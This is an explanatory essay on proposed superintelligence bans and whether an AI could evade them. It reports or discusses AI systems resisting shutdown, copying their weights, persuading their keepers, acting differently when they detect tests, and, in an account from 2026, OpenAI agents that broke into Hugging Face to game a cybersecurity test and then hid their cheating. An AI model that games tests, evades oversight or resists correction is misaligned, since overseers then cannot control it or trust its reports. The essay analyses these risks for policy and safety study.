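# Could a superintelligent AI evade a ban on its own development, and are such bans feasible?

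## What a ban on superintelligence is, and why some think it could be evaded

A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition, national or international, on developing AI that far exceeds human ability. No government has enacted one, but since 2023 the idea has moved from open letters to draft treaty text and to bills in the British Parliament and the US Congress. A recurring objection, the evasion argument, is that a ban would be futile because a system much cleverer than the people who wrote it would find a way round it. This objection combines several arguments, which are easier to distinguish after looking at what people want to forbid, how companies build AI systems now, and what kinds of ban have been proposed.

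### What the ban would forbid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, applied the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. A chess program does not qualify, even though it beats every human by a wide margin, because it does only one thing. A system that merely matched a competent professional at everything would not qualify either. Researchers usually call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they abbreviate artificial superintelligence to ASI.

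Campaigners and legislators do not all define superintelligence as Bostrom did. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known call for a ban, comes close, describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Bostrom's definition is the relevant one here because the evasion argument depends on the word "greatly". A system only about as able as its overseers might sometimes evade them, but it would not be unstoppable by definition.

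### How developers make a frontier model

No superintelligence exists. The closest things to it are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, and a ban would have to apply to how companies develop them.

A model is a file that holds a very long list of numbers called weights. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. A fixed program combines the weights with the user's text to produce a reply. The weights start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. In later stages, the model attempts whole tasks,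 such as repairing a computer program, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Nobody programs the resulting behaviour directly. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, writes that engineers "grow" these systems from piles of data. Scher and colleagues add that no one can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. This matters for evasion because a developer can train a model towards obeying the law and test whether it seems to, but cannot write the law into the model as code.

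Four things go into a frontier model: chips, data, algorithms and staff. The chips' share is the easiest to count. Developers express it as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where "weights" means those the model uses at each step and a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four to work out the correction. So a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to the figures Scher and colleagues give for two models of 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). The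 largest training runs of that year probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

Frontier training happens in data centres because it requires so much computation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers finish in months by linking thousands of chips.

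The other inputs are harder to measure. Data includes text, code, images, and problems whose answers a computer can check. Algorithms are the training methods. Better ones get more capability from the same compute, which researchers describe as higher algorithmic efficiency. Staff choose the methods, run experiments to test them, and keep training runs from failing.

Training the model is very expensive, but copying the file that contains its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

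Developers also increasingly run models as agents, which use software tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the British Parliament, the country's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that operators give an agent a task, perhaps with some rules, and the agent then works for hours or days and decides for itself how to do it. Narayan also cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute in which the length of cybersecurity task that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Agents now also do AI research. If AI systems did enough of the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those systems then did the next round, the result would be recursive self-improvement, which many people expect to be the fastest route to superintelligence.

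### From a six-month pause to draft laws

Most people who want a ban want it because developers cannot yet ensure that a system far more capable than they are will pursue the goals they intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Opinion is divided on how badly it could go, but in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

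The first widely noticed proposal was for a temporary pause. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The labs did not stop, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Some critics thought the request was unenforceable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, objected that the pause should have no fixed end because solving alignment might take decades.

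The institute's second attempt, the Statement on Superintelligence, was closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The ban would apply to a kind of system that nobody has built, not to GPT-4 and its successors. The signatories include Bengio; Hinton, another founder of the field; Steve Bannon; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. At a later count, the statement had 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition.

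The organisers also published a poll. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; now dated March 2026), reported that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5% from 100%. That overstates opposition because it counts the undecided as opponents. The 64% figure is more useful, though it comes from an organisation with a stake in the answer.

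A statement of two conditions leaves open nearly everything about how a ban would work, and others have since tried to work out the details. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. The British bill is unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). When more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

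### Permanent bans, temporary bans and slowdowns

People use "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" loosely. For example, the same sentence in the 2025 Statement drew three different descriptions. Bloomberg Law called it a ban in a headline, and the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, called it a moratorium in its newsletter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, told the institute that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a demand for adequate safety measures.

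The options differ in how they end. The US bill would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence itself. Such a ban has no built-in end, so it would stay in force unless a later Congress voted to repeal it.

A temporary ban may instead end on a set date. The 2023 letter is the nearest example, although it called for a pause of "at least" six months. Such a ban ends even if the problems that prompted it remain unsolved, so it makes sense only if its designers have a fair idea of how long solving them will take.

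The remaining type of temporary ban ends when stated conditions are met, and most current proposals contain one. Alongside its permanent ban, the US bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has established safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier bill, from March 2026, would have halted AI data centre construction until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the halt, as Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reported. Anyone can check whether such a law has passed or a regulator has issued rules, but it is far less clear who would certify a "broad scientific consensus" or how much agreement that would require.

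The Statement's signatories say that the prohibition should not end before the two conditions hold, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for ending it. A government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban. If scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would never end. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt until ASI can be developed safely, think that could take decades.

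A slowdown, unlike a ban, forbids no particular system. Developers keep building more capable models, but more slowly. The idea gained ground inside the industry in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents that were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, also of OpenAI, hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the labs share common safety standards. A lab can leave a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes, so the question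 of evasion hardly arises.

The length of a legal ban affects how hard it is to judge whether the ban could be evaded. A six-month ban has to work against today's chips and training methods, while a permanent one also has to work against anything invented later.

### Three meanings of "evade"

"Could it evade the ban?" is an ambiguous question, and most of the ambiguity sits in the word "it".

Read most literally, the question is whether a finished superintelligence could ignore the law. Supporters of a ban generally accept that it could. Before introducing the British bill, Sobel predicted in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and that it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. Sobel treats this prediction as the reason to legislate, but a sceptic of bans could accept all of it and take it as proof that legislation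 is pointless. They must therefore disagree about something other than how powerful the system would be.

"It" may also mean existing AI systems, so on this reading, unlike the first, there are real systems to test. These are not superintelligent, but some could be precursors, which developers could build up into a superintelligence or which could help to build one. They might help evade a ban because a person told them to, for instance by speeding up forbidden research. They might also do so unasked, by copying their own weights to an outside computer or hiding what a training run is for. Narayan told Parliament that in several incidents over the summer of 2026, agents had taken consequential actions "beyond what their operators intended".

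Humans could also evade the ban, through a covert project run by a company, a group or a government. People would make every decision, and the AI would only be the thing they were building. Scher and colleagues focus most on this possibility, and a key aim of their draft agreement is assurance that no party is running a secret programme. The relevant evidence concerns chips, electricity, informants and the record of earlier treaties.

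Each reading needs its own answer, but it is easy to switch between them mid-argument. For example, someone might claim that no law could constrain a superintelligent machine, then, when asked how it was built despite the ban, suggest a secret laboratory abroad. Such a laboratory may well exist, but the intelligence of the machine people hope to build there is not evidence that they can hide the work from others.

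## The argument that no human ban could bind a superintelligent system

People who think that no law could hold a superintelligent machine often start from a picture. An article in Scientific American offers a vivid one: hoping to control such a system is like thinking that "a strand of a spider’s web could restrain Godzilla". The picture may be right, but it is hard to check. As a list of premises, the evasion argument runs:

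1. A superintelligence would outperform the people enforcing a ban at planning, hacking and persuasion.
2. It would have reason to resist limits on its existence or growth.
3. Laws work only by deterring offenders, preventing offences or incapacitating offenders (as prison does), and each of these takes some advantage over the offender.
4. So a ban could not constrain a superintelligence.

Among legal scholars, Kolt (2026) comes close to making the full argument in *Superintelligence and Law*. Kolt lists sanctions a court might try on an AI agent, such as disabling it, confiscating its assets or destroying it. Kolt observes that once agents are more capable than humans, some of these sanctions may be impossible to carry out, and the threat of them might not deter the agent. Chesterman (2026) goes further in *From Slaves to Synths?*, suggesting that the question may one day be whether AI systems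 recognise humans, rather than whether human law recognises AI systems.

Two published attacks on the 2025 campaign for a ban make objections that don't depend on a machine evading the law. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the Statement on Superintelligence a futile attempt to halt technological progress, which is a claim about people. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, includes the line "You can’t ban something that doesn’t exist" and treats the runaway machine as a stock theme of science fiction.

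In its strongest form, the evasion argument is that even a fallible system could escape a ban, because enforcers must stop every attempt and one success is enough. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. A system that works much faster than people, in many copies, might make 500 attempts quickly. The Scientific American article raises a similar concern, that any method of control will be "probabilistic, not airtight". The weak point in the calculation is the assumption of independence, since a guard who notices the first failed attempt can shut the system down before it tries again.

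### How far intelligence replaces resources and time

The first premise nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence, since such a system would be better than people at making plans, finding flaws in software and working out what would persuade a particular official. But this does not guarantee that the system would win, because the outcome also depends on each side's starting position. Even the strongest chess engine, left with only a king, will lose to a competent player who still has a queen.

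Intelligence cannot directly overcome some obstacles, though the word can suggest that a system with enough of it could do anything. A chip factory takes years to build, cells in a dish take time to divide, and an experiment has to run before anyone has the result. No amount of intelligence would make it feasible to guess a random 128-bit key, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A superintelligence would also need chips and electricity to run, and these are in buildings that people can enter.

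However, a clever attacker would get the key by tricking the person who holds it or finding a flaw in the program that uses it, rather than by guessing. A system could also use its intelligence to acquire the resources that intelligence cannot replace. With internet access, it could earn or steal money and spend it on computing power and labour. Kolt points to websites that already offer human workers to AI agents that need someone in the physical world. And because a model's weights are so easy to copy, the system could run more copies of itself in every extra data centre it got into.

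Persuasion might be the hardest advantage to guard against, because the people containing a superintelligence could themselves be persuaded. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI that could only talk, and tried to get a human gatekeeper to let it out. The paper takes this to show that even an AI that only answers questions could manipulate its keepers. This is weak evidence, because the gatekeepers were playing a game and nothing real depended on the outcome. But a human played the AI, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

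So the first premise is safe as a claim about skill, but whether the system would prevail depends on how much it controls and how long it has gone unnoticed. The premise is most convincing for a system that has been at large for months, and least convincing for one in its first hour on a single cluster whose operators are watching it and willing to turn it off.

### Why almost any goal could be a reason to resist

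The original argument for the second premise comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. The premise can sound like a projection of human fears onto a machine, but this argument does not rely on fear.

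Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so by that goal nearly any action that keeps it running is better than letting someone unplug it. More computers and better algorithms would help it play better chess, so it has reason to seek those too.

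A line of algebra makes the structure clearer. Let V be the value the system places on reaching its goal, p the chance that it gets there if it keeps running, q the chance that the goal comes about anyway if someone shuts the system down, and c the cost of resisting. Resistance is the better choice whenever

(p − q) × V > c

The system's survival has no value of its own in this formula. It matters only because it makes p larger than q.

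Bostrom later gave this pattern its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal could lead to this. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to recount and re-inspect them, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had some downside for the system or it had something better to do.

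Omohundro applied the idea to limits on self-improvement as well. He predicted that if engineers keep a system away from its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it something like disgust at changing itself, it may build a second program to make the changes instead. "There are a million ways to get around constraints," Omohundro concluded, and he called the attempt to stop self-improvement hopeless. This is very close to the evasion argument, with "law" in place of "operating system barriers". Self-improvement is also the only way the machine itself could break a ban on development. Its makers committed the original offence by creating it, but it would commit a new one if it built a more capable successor.

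Sceptics reply that goals need not include self-preservation. That alone does not answer the argument, because the chess robot's goal does not include it either. Stronger replies dispute the values in the formula. If a system's goal is only to answer the current question, and nothing that happens afterwards counts for or against it, then p equals q once it has answered, and it gains nothing by staying on. If training has made the system strongly averse to disobedience, c is large. Omohundro allowed for this by defining the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

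Sceptics can also question how much Omohundro can conclude from economics. The talk relies on a theorem that any agent must act as if it were maximising some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, or else others can exploit it. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles for ever. But the theorem allows the score to reward almost anything, so an agent that always lets its operators switch it off can be as consistent as one that always wants another game of chess.

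One drive on Omohundro's list, the drive to preserve current goals, gives a system a reason not to evade a ban. A smarter successor might have different goals, and Omohundro expected systems with this drive to deliberate carefully before changing themselves. A superintelligence that had not solved the alignment problem for its own successors might therefore see some merit in a ban on building them.

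*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that most current systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A single call to a language model often leaves no memory unless developers add it. This describes many products fairly, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which someone would presumably build to pursue long and difficult projects.

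The main disagreement is over whether designers can reliably produce a powerful system whose goals give it no reason to resist. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but developers cannot guarantee it because they cannot write goals directly into a model's weights. The premise that a superintelligent system would resist is best treated as a plausible default, and it would be rash to design a ban that depends on the system being an exception.

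### What a penalty needs in order to deter

The third premise is about how law works, and deterrence is the part with an exact theory. It comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker set aside special theories of the criminal mind and assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more out of it than out of spending their time and resources in other ways. The expected utility of an offence is

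EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction (not the p of the chess robot), and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf. If the lawful alternative counts as zero, the punishment deters when

p × f > Y

A hypothetical company that cares only about money expects a forbidden training run to bring in $20 billion more than its lawful business would. The total penalty, including fines and confiscated chips, is $50 billion, and the company puts its chance of conviction at 30%. The expected penalty is 0.3 × $50 billion = $15 billion, so the company goes ahead. If better inspection raises the chance of conviction to 50%, the expected penalty becomes $25 billion and the company complies. Raising the penalty to $70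 billion without better inspection would also deter the company, because the expected penalty would be $21 billion, but only if it has $70 billion to lose. A company with just $40 billion cannot pay more than that, so deterring it requires a chance of conviction above 50%, however large the legal penalty is.

All three numbers are uncertain, but the company's accountants can estimate the gain, the law sets the penalty, and the inspectors' record gives some idea of the probability. For a software agent, it is not clear what any of the three terms would measure.

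The agent's gain would have to be measured in terms of whatever training has led it to pursue, and nobody can confidently determine that from its weights. The penalty is even harder to measure. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. Kolt's earlier *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that AI agents do not, by default, value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would affect them. A fine also requires the agent to own property. Chesterman notes that if a self-driving car were a legal person and had to pay for the damage it caused, the payment would be an empty formality if the car owned nothing.

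Even the probability of conviction depends on there being a single offender whom the authorities can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares AI agents to "phoenix companies", which close to escape their debts and reopen under a new name, because a sanctioned agent could potentially clone itself and acquire new credentials. If five identical copies are running and a court orders one deleted, it is unclear whether the court has punished the whole offender, part of it, or no one.

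Some legal scholars think deterrence can still work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, maintains that an agent can have goals without feeling fear or pain. "Want" can simply mean that the agent behaves in ways that tend to bring something about, so a penalty that makes that outcome less likely could count as a loss. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that AI systems with property would have something to lose. These ideas are reasonable for agents of moderate ability, but a system that developers have built to value its own continuation might resist shutdown or hide its defects. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* warns that trying to make punishment work could therefore create the evasion it was meant to stop.

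If a superintelligence can hide from its enforcers or fend them off, the probability that it is punished, p, is close to zero. At p = 0.0001, the penalty has to be more than 10,000 times as large as the gain to deter it.

Some experimental evidence on how AI agents respond to punishment comes from a game. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten AI agents, all based on the Grok model, that could intimidate, punch and rob one another. In one study, other agents could report these crimes, and an offender lost points for each proven report. An agent called Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

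The penalties may have failed here because they were too small. In the researchers' example, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points even when proof was nearly certain, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Both are less than the 80 points gained, so Becker's condition predicts that crime would continue. Anchor's written reasoning does suggest that it treated reports as more of the conflict it wanted, and not as a loss. But one agent instructed to cause trouble, facing penalties that were too small, cannot settle whether penalties deter AI systems.

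### Locks, prisons and obedience

Hyland-Wood and colleagues had much better results with prevention. In 18 runs, a strict software rule checked each action before it took effect and blocked all 341 attempted crimes. This result deserves somewhat less weight because the researchers designed the system they were testing and the agents had no means of attacking it.

The result still shows that the third premise should not be read as requiring greater intelligence. Prevention requires some advantage over the offender, but a lock can stop a burglar without being cleverer. The rule worked because the software applied it to every action, and it would have worked equally well on a smarter agent limited to the same list of actions. A superintelligence might not be limited to such a list, and could look for a way around the rule or a flaw in the software, which the Grok agents never had the chance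 to do.

Incapacitation raises similar difficulties. Becker notes that prison reduces offences partly because people cannot commit them while they are inside. For software, the equivalent is to shut down every running copy and secure every stored one. Enforcers don't need great intelligence to do this if all the copies are in one building whose owner cooperates, but if there are copies in many countries and some are hidden, they first have to find them.

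The premise is also wrong because fear of punishment is not the only reason people obey the law. Most people refrain from murder without calculating the likely punishment. Kolt distinguishes theories in which people obey the law because of incentives from those in which they obey because they accept it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the second attitude the "internal point of view", in which people use the law as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct. If developers could give a superintelligence that attitude, it would obey a law that nobody could enforce.

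Building a machine that sincerely accepts the law would answer the evasion argument, but this is a version of the alignment problem, which is still unsolved. Kolt calls the task "a tall order". A superintelligent agent might avoid obvious violations while committing others that humans could not detect. Current models can often recognize tests, and they behave differently when they do, which makes the tests less informative.

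### What the containment theorem proves

Alfonseca and colleagues prove a sound theorem in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, but it is narrower than the title, which suggests a mathematical proof of the fourth step.

They start from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can take every possible program and input and always say correctly which will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a procedure called Harm, which would take any program and any input and always say correctly whether running the program would harm humans. To show that Harm cannot exist, they describe a third program, HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

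1. It runs some other program, T, on an input, I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T finishes, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes and is harmless if T runs forever. Anyone who had the Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T finishes. Since T can be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the Harm procedure cannot exist. The researchers assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and they conclude that no algorithm can contain it perfectly.

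The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but it doesn't prevent people from reaching correct verdicts on particular ones. The paper's own example of the difficulty shows this. An abstract machine with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. In 2021 nobody had proved that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that eventually stops. An online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved it in 2024, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

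Alfonseca and colleagues mention other limits to their argument. Approximate methods can still work, with an error rate that might be very small but never zero. Engineers can prove that certain restricted kinds of programs are safe, as they do for train scheduling, but the researchers doubt that a superintelligence restricted in this way would still be useful. They also point out that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee that these will not start a nuclear war. The theorem applies to programs in general, including smartphone apps, so it cannot explain why a superintelligence would be especially hard to control. The researchers' better reason for concern is that experience with ordinary software may be a poor guide to a machine that learns and adapts.

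The paper defines a successful control strategy as one that stops the program when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. The impossibility result depends on requiring both. A one-line procedure that refuses to run anything would stop every harmful program, but it would be useless to someone who wants the benefits of a superintelligence. A ban gives up those benefits for one class of system. Its supporters do not have to predict which superintelligences would be harmful, because they are asking people not to build any. Results about Turing machines do not show whether companies and governments can hold back, because that depends on institutions.

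A related result, Rice's theorem, does matter for drafting a ban. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues, who also discuss the theorem, count superintelligence as one such behaviour. Lawmakers therefore cannot expect a test that correctly determines whether any given program is superintelligent. They would have to base the law on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training.

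### A system that already exists

With these exceptions, the evasion argument is that a superintelligence would probably be beyond the law's reach if its goals conflicted with the law and it had the time and access to gather resources. Ban supporters such as Sobel accept this and still want a ban. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also want one. On their website, in answer to the question *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they argue that a ban today would not have to be particularly invasive, because cutting-edge AI takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips.

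The evasion argument assumes that someone has already built the machine. A system can't outplan the people enforcing a ban until it is running, and a chess-playing robot can't resist being turned off until then either. If the argument is sound, it shows that a ban would come too late for a superintelligence that already exists. It leaves open whether a ban could stop people from building one, and supporters of a ban focus their reply on that question.

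## Why a ban acts before the system exists, and where it must draw the line

Supporters of a ban answer the evasion argument by looking at when the ban has to work. Their answer, the timing reply, has four steps:

1. A ban on creating superintelligence gives orders to people and organisations, because only they can build the first one.
2. They obey or disobey before any superintelligence exists.
3. Something that does not exist cannot evade anything.
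4. So a superintelligence cannot evade the ban on its own creation.

A ban could still fail, for instance if a company trained the system in secret, but then the company, not the AI, would have evaded it. The company's secrecy would depend on how well it could hide thousands of chips and the staff who run them, and the intelligence of a system it had not yet built could not help with that.

The premise most likely to stop being true is that only people can build a superintelligence. AI agents already do some AI research, and a precursor that did most of it might conceal the work or continue after its operators told it to stop. Such a precursor would already exist, so the third step of the argument would not apply to it. The premise holds for now because people still own the chips, pay for the electricity and start the training runs.

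Biosafety law relies on the same timing. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 began to spread worldwide, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody could recall it, and its descendants infected people for about three decades. No law could have restrained the virus, but few people think laboratory safety rules are futile, because the rules apply to the people who might let a virus out. A superintelligence ban is harder to draft than these rules, because it has to describe something nobody has seen, whereas officials can work from a list of dangerous viruses, most of which already exist in nature or in freezers.

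If the timing reply is right, the evasion argument becomes a reason to act early. Let s be the chance that a ban stops everyone from building a superintelligence, and r the chance that people could regain control of one if the ban failed. The chance of avoiding an uncontrolled superintelligence is then

s + (1 − s) × r

Suppose r is 0.9, as it might be for a faulty product that the manufacturer can recall. Improving the ban from s = 0.5 to s = 0.6 then raises the total only from 0.95 to 0.96. But the evasion argument implies that r is close to zero, so the same improvement raises the total from about 0.5 to about 0.6. A slightly better ban therefore helps more if a superintelligence would be harder to control once it exists.

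Some opponents may accept this algebra and still reject a ban because they expect superintelligence to be harmless or think that no government could raise s by much. The formula also leaves out the benefits lost under a ban, and these losses grow as lawmakers move the line earlier and prohibit more systems that are useful.

### The act that someone has to see

For the timing reply to work in practice, building a superintelligence must involve some human act that the law can forbid and that outsiders can detect while they still have time to stop it. In short:

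time to notice + time to stop < time until the system is dangerous

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, the partly trained model would be dangerous from day 80, and inspectors need 30 days to notice a violation and another 20 to stop it. If the law forbids starting the run, inspectors stop it on day 50. If the law forbids only possessing a superintelligent model, nobody breaks the law until day 80, and inspectors don't stop the violation until day 130.

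A team could aim for a modest improvement and find out only after training that its model is superintelligent. Developers choose the data and the compute in advance, but they learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and some abilities appear only when people give it software tools or more time to work on a problem. If the law banned only superintelligence, the team would learn that it had broken the law when it tested the finished model. It could test saved copies during training, but a model that detects a test may perform below its true ability. Outsiders, however, could have seen from the start that the training run was very large.

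Modification is harder to deal with. Someone might make a lawful model superintelligent through further training, through better tools, or by getting thousands of copies to work together. The original developer may have done nothing wrong, and the decisive step may be small. If the model is open-weight, anyone could take that step. Sanders and Casar tried to cover this in the summary of their bill published on 3 September, which includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. This puts the duty on the original developer, who can at least be identified but would have to guess what others will later discover about the model.

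The last case is a superintelligence developed inside a company without its managers' knowledge. If a few researchers are building it, this is a small covert project, and colleagues may notice and report them. If the company's AI agents are building it unasked, there may have been no human decision to build it. In the Hugging Face affair of July 2026, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what more than 1,000 of its own agents were doing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents also tried to hide their cheating. They were not building a successor, and two weeks is short compared with a frontier training run, but the episode is a reason to doubt that managers always know what their agents are doing. Even if agents built a superintelligence unasked, people would still have given them a great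 deal of compute and the freedom to decide how to use it.

So a workable ban has to forbid or control something people do long before they have a superintelligence. The British and US bills do this in different ways.

### Defining the banned thing by what it can do

The British bill began as a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. The draft, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could gravely harm national security through its power to "circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Parliament's version may differ in places, but the definition that Pinsent Masons quoted when Sobel introduced the bill in September is almost identical.

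This definition covers any system that could defeat the authorities, an ability the evasion argument takes for granted, whether or not the system is more intelligent than people. A brilliant system would be legal if the police could always switch it off, while a much narrower one might be illegal if it could disable the army's communications. The line would also move without any change to the model, because a system that could defeat today's police computers might be unable to defeat next year's.

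The US definition covers any system that meets either of two tests. The first compares the system with humans. Sanders and Casar's summary set the standard at "match or exceed", but they had apparently dropped "match" by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), which links to the bill text, describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also uses "exceeds". A system that only equals people at most things would therefore meet the test in the summary but not the later one. The second test covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

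Even with "exceeds", the threshold is well below Bostrom's, which requires a system to be far better than people. It is also unclear which people the system must outperform. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks and lose to specialists at many of them. Whether it beats humans at "most" tasks also depends on who lists the tasks and how finely they divide them.

Criminal lawyers commonly object to offences that depend on an outcome in this way, because people should be able to tell beforehand whether what they plan to do is a crime. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, also requires reasonable clarity. A researcher who starts a training run cannot know whether the resulting model will outperform people at most tasks, or could outmanoeuvre the police.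 Waiting for the outcome may also be impractical. Courts are still there to try a homicide after the death, but people who fear superintelligence doubt that courts would still be there after someone had built one.

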